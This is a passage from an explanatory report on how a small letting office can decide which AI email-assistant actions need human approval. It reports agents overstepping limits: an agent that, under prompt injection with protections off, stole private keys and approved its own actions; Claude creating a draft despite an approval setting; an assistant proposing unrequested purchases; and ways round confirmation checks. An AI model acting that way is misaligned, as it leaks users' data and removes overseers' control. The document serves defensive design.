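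The model estimates how long this takes for every possible position of the next check. If the user last confirmed step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish the task is:

```
time to confirm step j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × best time from j onwards
+ sum over each step m from i+1 to j:
    P(first error is at m)
    × (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m
       + time to correct step m
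       + time to redo steps m to j
       + best time from m−1 onwards)
```

The probability that the first error since the last check is at step m is the chance that every step in between succeeded, multiplied by the chance that step m failed. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, storing the best next check for each step. It puts checks closer together when steps often fail or take long to redo, and further apart when checking is slow.

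Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Every participant did each type of task both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checks would probably save less time with a more reliable agent. Participants were also poor judges of which tasks needed checks. They considered shopping cart tasks trivial, but agents often failed at them.

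For email, the model has two important gaps. It considers only time, so a leaked account number counts as no worse than a wrong item in a cart. It also assumes that a person who checks a step always recognises an error, although participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for consequences other than lost time and require checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

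The model is more useful for the work before a send. Before the assistant writes 40 inspection notices, the manager can confirm the date and the list of flats. She can then fix a wrong date in seconds instead of having 40 spoiled drafts. She still has to check the finished notices for errors the assistant introduced later.

### Ways to choose which actions need review

A gateway can't calculate p, r and L for each action, so it needs a simpler test.

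Fixed classes of action are the easiest to enforce. The office could require approval for every send, payment and permanent deletion, and let the assistant read and label messages freely. But each class covers very different actions. An email with an inspection date and an email with a list of account numbers both count as sends, so the office has to review too much or too little unless its approval rule also depends on the content.

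Sorting tools into classes is also difficult when an agent has many of them, though an office with 20 tools can do it by hand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model do the sorting using each tool's name, description and list of inputs. In a simulation where the user had banned one class of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools in that class and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses only to 11%, because the model had high confidence in most of its mistakes. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools.

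Requiring approval for first-time recipients catches most attempts to send data to a stranger and spares the manager from reviewing most routine mail. But like an allowlist, it misses errors in messages to people the office already knows, and it saves little work if the agent mostly answers strangers.

Thresholds work well when a number measures the harm, such as the amount of a payment or the number of messages to delete. An agent can stay below a threshold by splitting an action, so the gateway should add up the amounts over a day or a week. Thresholds can also let through small unwanted purchases. In a simulation by Yan, an assistant proposed a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for, and a $50 threshold would have let it buy both. Email has no obvious equivalent of an amount, because one short message can do more damage than 100 long ones. The office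 could instead require review for any message that contains an account number, but an attacker could have the assistant disguise the digits.

A language model can judge each action in context, including its content and the user's request, so it can handle cases the builder didn't anticipate. But the model can make mistakes, and an attacker's text may influence it. Its decisions can also be hard to predict, so the manager may not know which messages will reach her.

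### Magentic-UI's action guards

Magentic-UI, the browser agent from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, combines fixed classes with a model. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how its developers label every type of action according to whether it is irreversible:

- **Always**, such as uploading a file. The agent has to ask the user.
- **Never**, such as scrolling a page. The action runs immediately.
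- **Maybe**, such as clicking a button. A language model decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The judge can't approve an upload, because the fixed label for uploads requires the user's approval. The judge has the most influence over clicks, which are the hardest actions to classify because the same type of click can open a menu or submit a payment.

Asking only before irreversible actions also misses some risks. Reading a tenant's file changes nothing, but it gives the agent her account number, which a later action can leak. Opening a web page can leak data too, so Magentic-UI has a list of allowed websites and asks the user before visiting any other.

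Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake login requests and prompt injection, and none succeeded with the default settings. The agent also ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords and needed approval for new plans, so this result doesn't show how well the guards work by themselves. When the researchers turned off the protections, prompt injection made the agent steal private keys and log in to its own interface to approve its actions.

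Twelve people who tried Magentic-UI disagreed about how often it should ask for approval. Six thought it was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, subscriptions and emails.

A similar combination would make sense for the letting office. The gateway would always ask about bank details and new recipients, and never about reading or labelling mail. A model could check the remaining messages and request reviews, but it could not cancel a review that a fixed rule requires. If an attacker fooled the model, the office would lose only the extra reviews the model would have requested.

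### What happens when users write the rules

Yan also tested whether people make better decisions if they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

One group approved every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

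| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Model, then user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User's own rules, then user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions only when the approval requests came. They approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. Only 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

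Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as an unrequested action, though many travellers might welcome it. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the model group wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

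The results also don't support the idea that people who get fewer approval requests automatically review each one more carefully. Participants who got 10 requests approved 46% of the actions they hadn't asked for, while those who got 18 approved 40%. But sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for approval fatigue to develop.

An "ask" rule is useful when the reviewer will know something when a request arrives that she doesn't know when she writes the rule. For example, the manager can't tell in advance which enquirers deserve a long reply. But she already knows that no email should contain two tenants' account numbers, so she should choose "never" for that.

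### Claude

Claude's Gmail connector became able to send mail in August 2026. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported that a user who asked for a reply might not see it before it went out. According to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, Anthropic later clarified that requiring approval was the default.

In late October, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still described approval as the default for sending, replying to and forwarding email. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decided whether members could allow these actions without approving each one.

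By late November, the same help page described that default as applying only "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve each send can choose Manual mode, or set the tool to "Always ask" where that option is available.

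The default also depends on where someone uses Claude. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists three modes, called Manual, Auto and Skip. Skip runs actions without approval or an automated check. Auto is the default in the side panel of Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A letting office that wants to approve every email should have its owner require approval for the whole organisation, because a member could otherwise turn off approval requests by changing modes.

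### Google

In preview, Google's Gmail server could only save drafts. At the general release on 24 November 2026, Google announced that its Workspace servers now require user confirmation for sensitive operations, such as sending email, changing who can open a Drive file, or making bulk edits (Help Net Security, *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*).

Google enforces these fixed classes on its own servers, where the agent can't change them. According to Google's setup guide, the servers return a confirmation form for sensitive calls, but the connected application has to show it to a person. If a badly built application filled in the form automatically, the email could go out without anyone approving it.

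An agent could also avoid the confirmation by using Gmail's ordinary API, where a token that permits drafting also permits sending. From 1 February 2027, Google will require agents to connect through its MCP servers or its command-line tool, which also asks for confirmation. Conventional applications can still use the ordinary API, so the rule's effect will depend on how well Google detects agents registered as conventional applications.

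Google also plans to offer time-limited approvals, and restrictions that keep outside agents from reading designated emails, files and folders. The reading restrictions would help the letting office more, because an assistant that can't read the bank details can't leak them, no matter who approves its messages.

### ChatGPT and the wider pattern

Michael and Roesner (2026) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT in late May and early June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that its approval rules differed greatly between modes. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user about every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings. ChatGPT took actions without asking that needed approval in chat mode, such as accessing Gmail.

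They also tested Claude, Cowork and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and found that all five products tended either to ask the user constantly or to let a language model decide, with little explanation or control. With Claude's "Needs approval" setting on, Claude still created an email draft without asking the user, and said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Codex's setting for automated review was clearer and off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session.

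The tests came before Claude could send Gmail messages and before Google's general release, so the details may have changed. Claude's Auto mode still fits the pattern, because a model approves actions instead of the user.

Research prototypes offer more options, but Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems and found none that combined three qualities an office would want: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model. Only six of the 21 clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and commercial products did better on this.

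### Relaxing restrictions as an agent builds a record

Staff who start by reviewing everything an agent does will eventually wonder whether they still need to. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work needs checking until they have done the job correctly several times.

Their model can reflect this by updating each step's success rate. It starts with an assumed number of successes and failures and adds each new result. If the office starts with nine successes and one failure, the estimated error rate is 10%. After 81 correct replies in a row, it falls to 1 in 91, just below the 1-in-90 level at which reviewing inspection dates stops being worthwhile. At ten routine replies a day, that would take less than two weeks.

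For messages with bank details, the estimated error rate would have to fall below 1 in 30,000. That would take almost 30,000 correct messages in a row, or about 60 years at two each working day. The office can therefore justify relaxing its review of routine replies fairly soon, but it could not realistically build a long enough record to do the same for messages with bank details.

The main argument for relaxing approval requirements is that it saves labour. Reviewing 2,500 routine replies a year at 50p each costs £1,250. Relaxing the requirements also leaves the manager with fewer requests, which may help her check the important ones more carefully. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that users may want fewer approvals as they come to trust an agent.

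The main argument against ending checks once an assistant has done well is that a good record on ordinary mail is weak evidence of how it will handle rare attacks. If one incoming message in 2,000 contained an attack that always worked, a run of 1,000 messages would still have about a 61% chance of containing no attack, and the assistant would have a perfect record despite having no resistance. An attacker might also wait until the office has stopped checking.

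The record may be too favourable, because the office will count a message as a success if the manager misses an error in it and nobody complains. The office should start a new record when the provider changes the model or the assistant gets new tools, because the old record describes a different system.

Some researchers want software to learn from users' decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 users about sharing data with agents and built a preliminary model to predict which permissions they would grant. This could remove many repetitive questions, but if a tired reviewer approves requests without reading them, the system may learn to approve similar ones. Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update their rules from users' decisions without giving users a way to prevent or reverse the changes.

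The office can resolve most of this disagreement by relaxing the review requirement for one type of message at a time. For example, the assistant could send inspection dates without review to tenants on the allowlist, if the message contains no links, attachments or account numbers. The allowlist and content checks would stay in place however good the assistant's record became, since they limit what a successful attack can do. The permission should expire after a few months, so someone has to decide whether to renew it.

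### Sampling sent messages

The office can also let routine messages go out immediately and have the manager check a random sample afterwards. This takes less work than reviewing every draft and shows whether the assistant's work is getting worse, but it can't stop a harmful message from going out.

The more messages a manager checks, the sooner she is likely to notice a problem. Suppose the assistant sends 50 routine replies a week and starts getting 5% of them wrong, perhaps because a price list is out of date. If the manager checks five a week and catches 75% of the errors in them, she would need about 16 weeks to have a 95% chance of noticing the problem. By then, about 40 tenants would have received wrong information. If she checked 25 a week, she would need just over three weeks.

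A company that sends 5,000 messages a week has a 98% chance of noticing the same problem in the first week if it checks only 2% of them. So sampling suits large senders better than small offices, which may need to check half their routine mail to notice a problem quickly.

Checking a sample of sent emails is a poor defence against a single theft. With a 10% sample and the same 75% catch rate, the manager would have a 7.5% chance of noticing one email that leaked every tenant's bank details, and the attacker would already have it by then. Messages that could do that much damage should remain drafts.

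The gateway should choose a random sample for the manager to check, and the assistant shouldn't have access to the selection. The manager can also check unusual messages, such as very long replies, but she should leave them out of her estimate of the overall error rate because they are probably wrong more often. If the random sample contains a serious mistake, the gateway should go back to saving that type of message as a draft until someone has found the cause.
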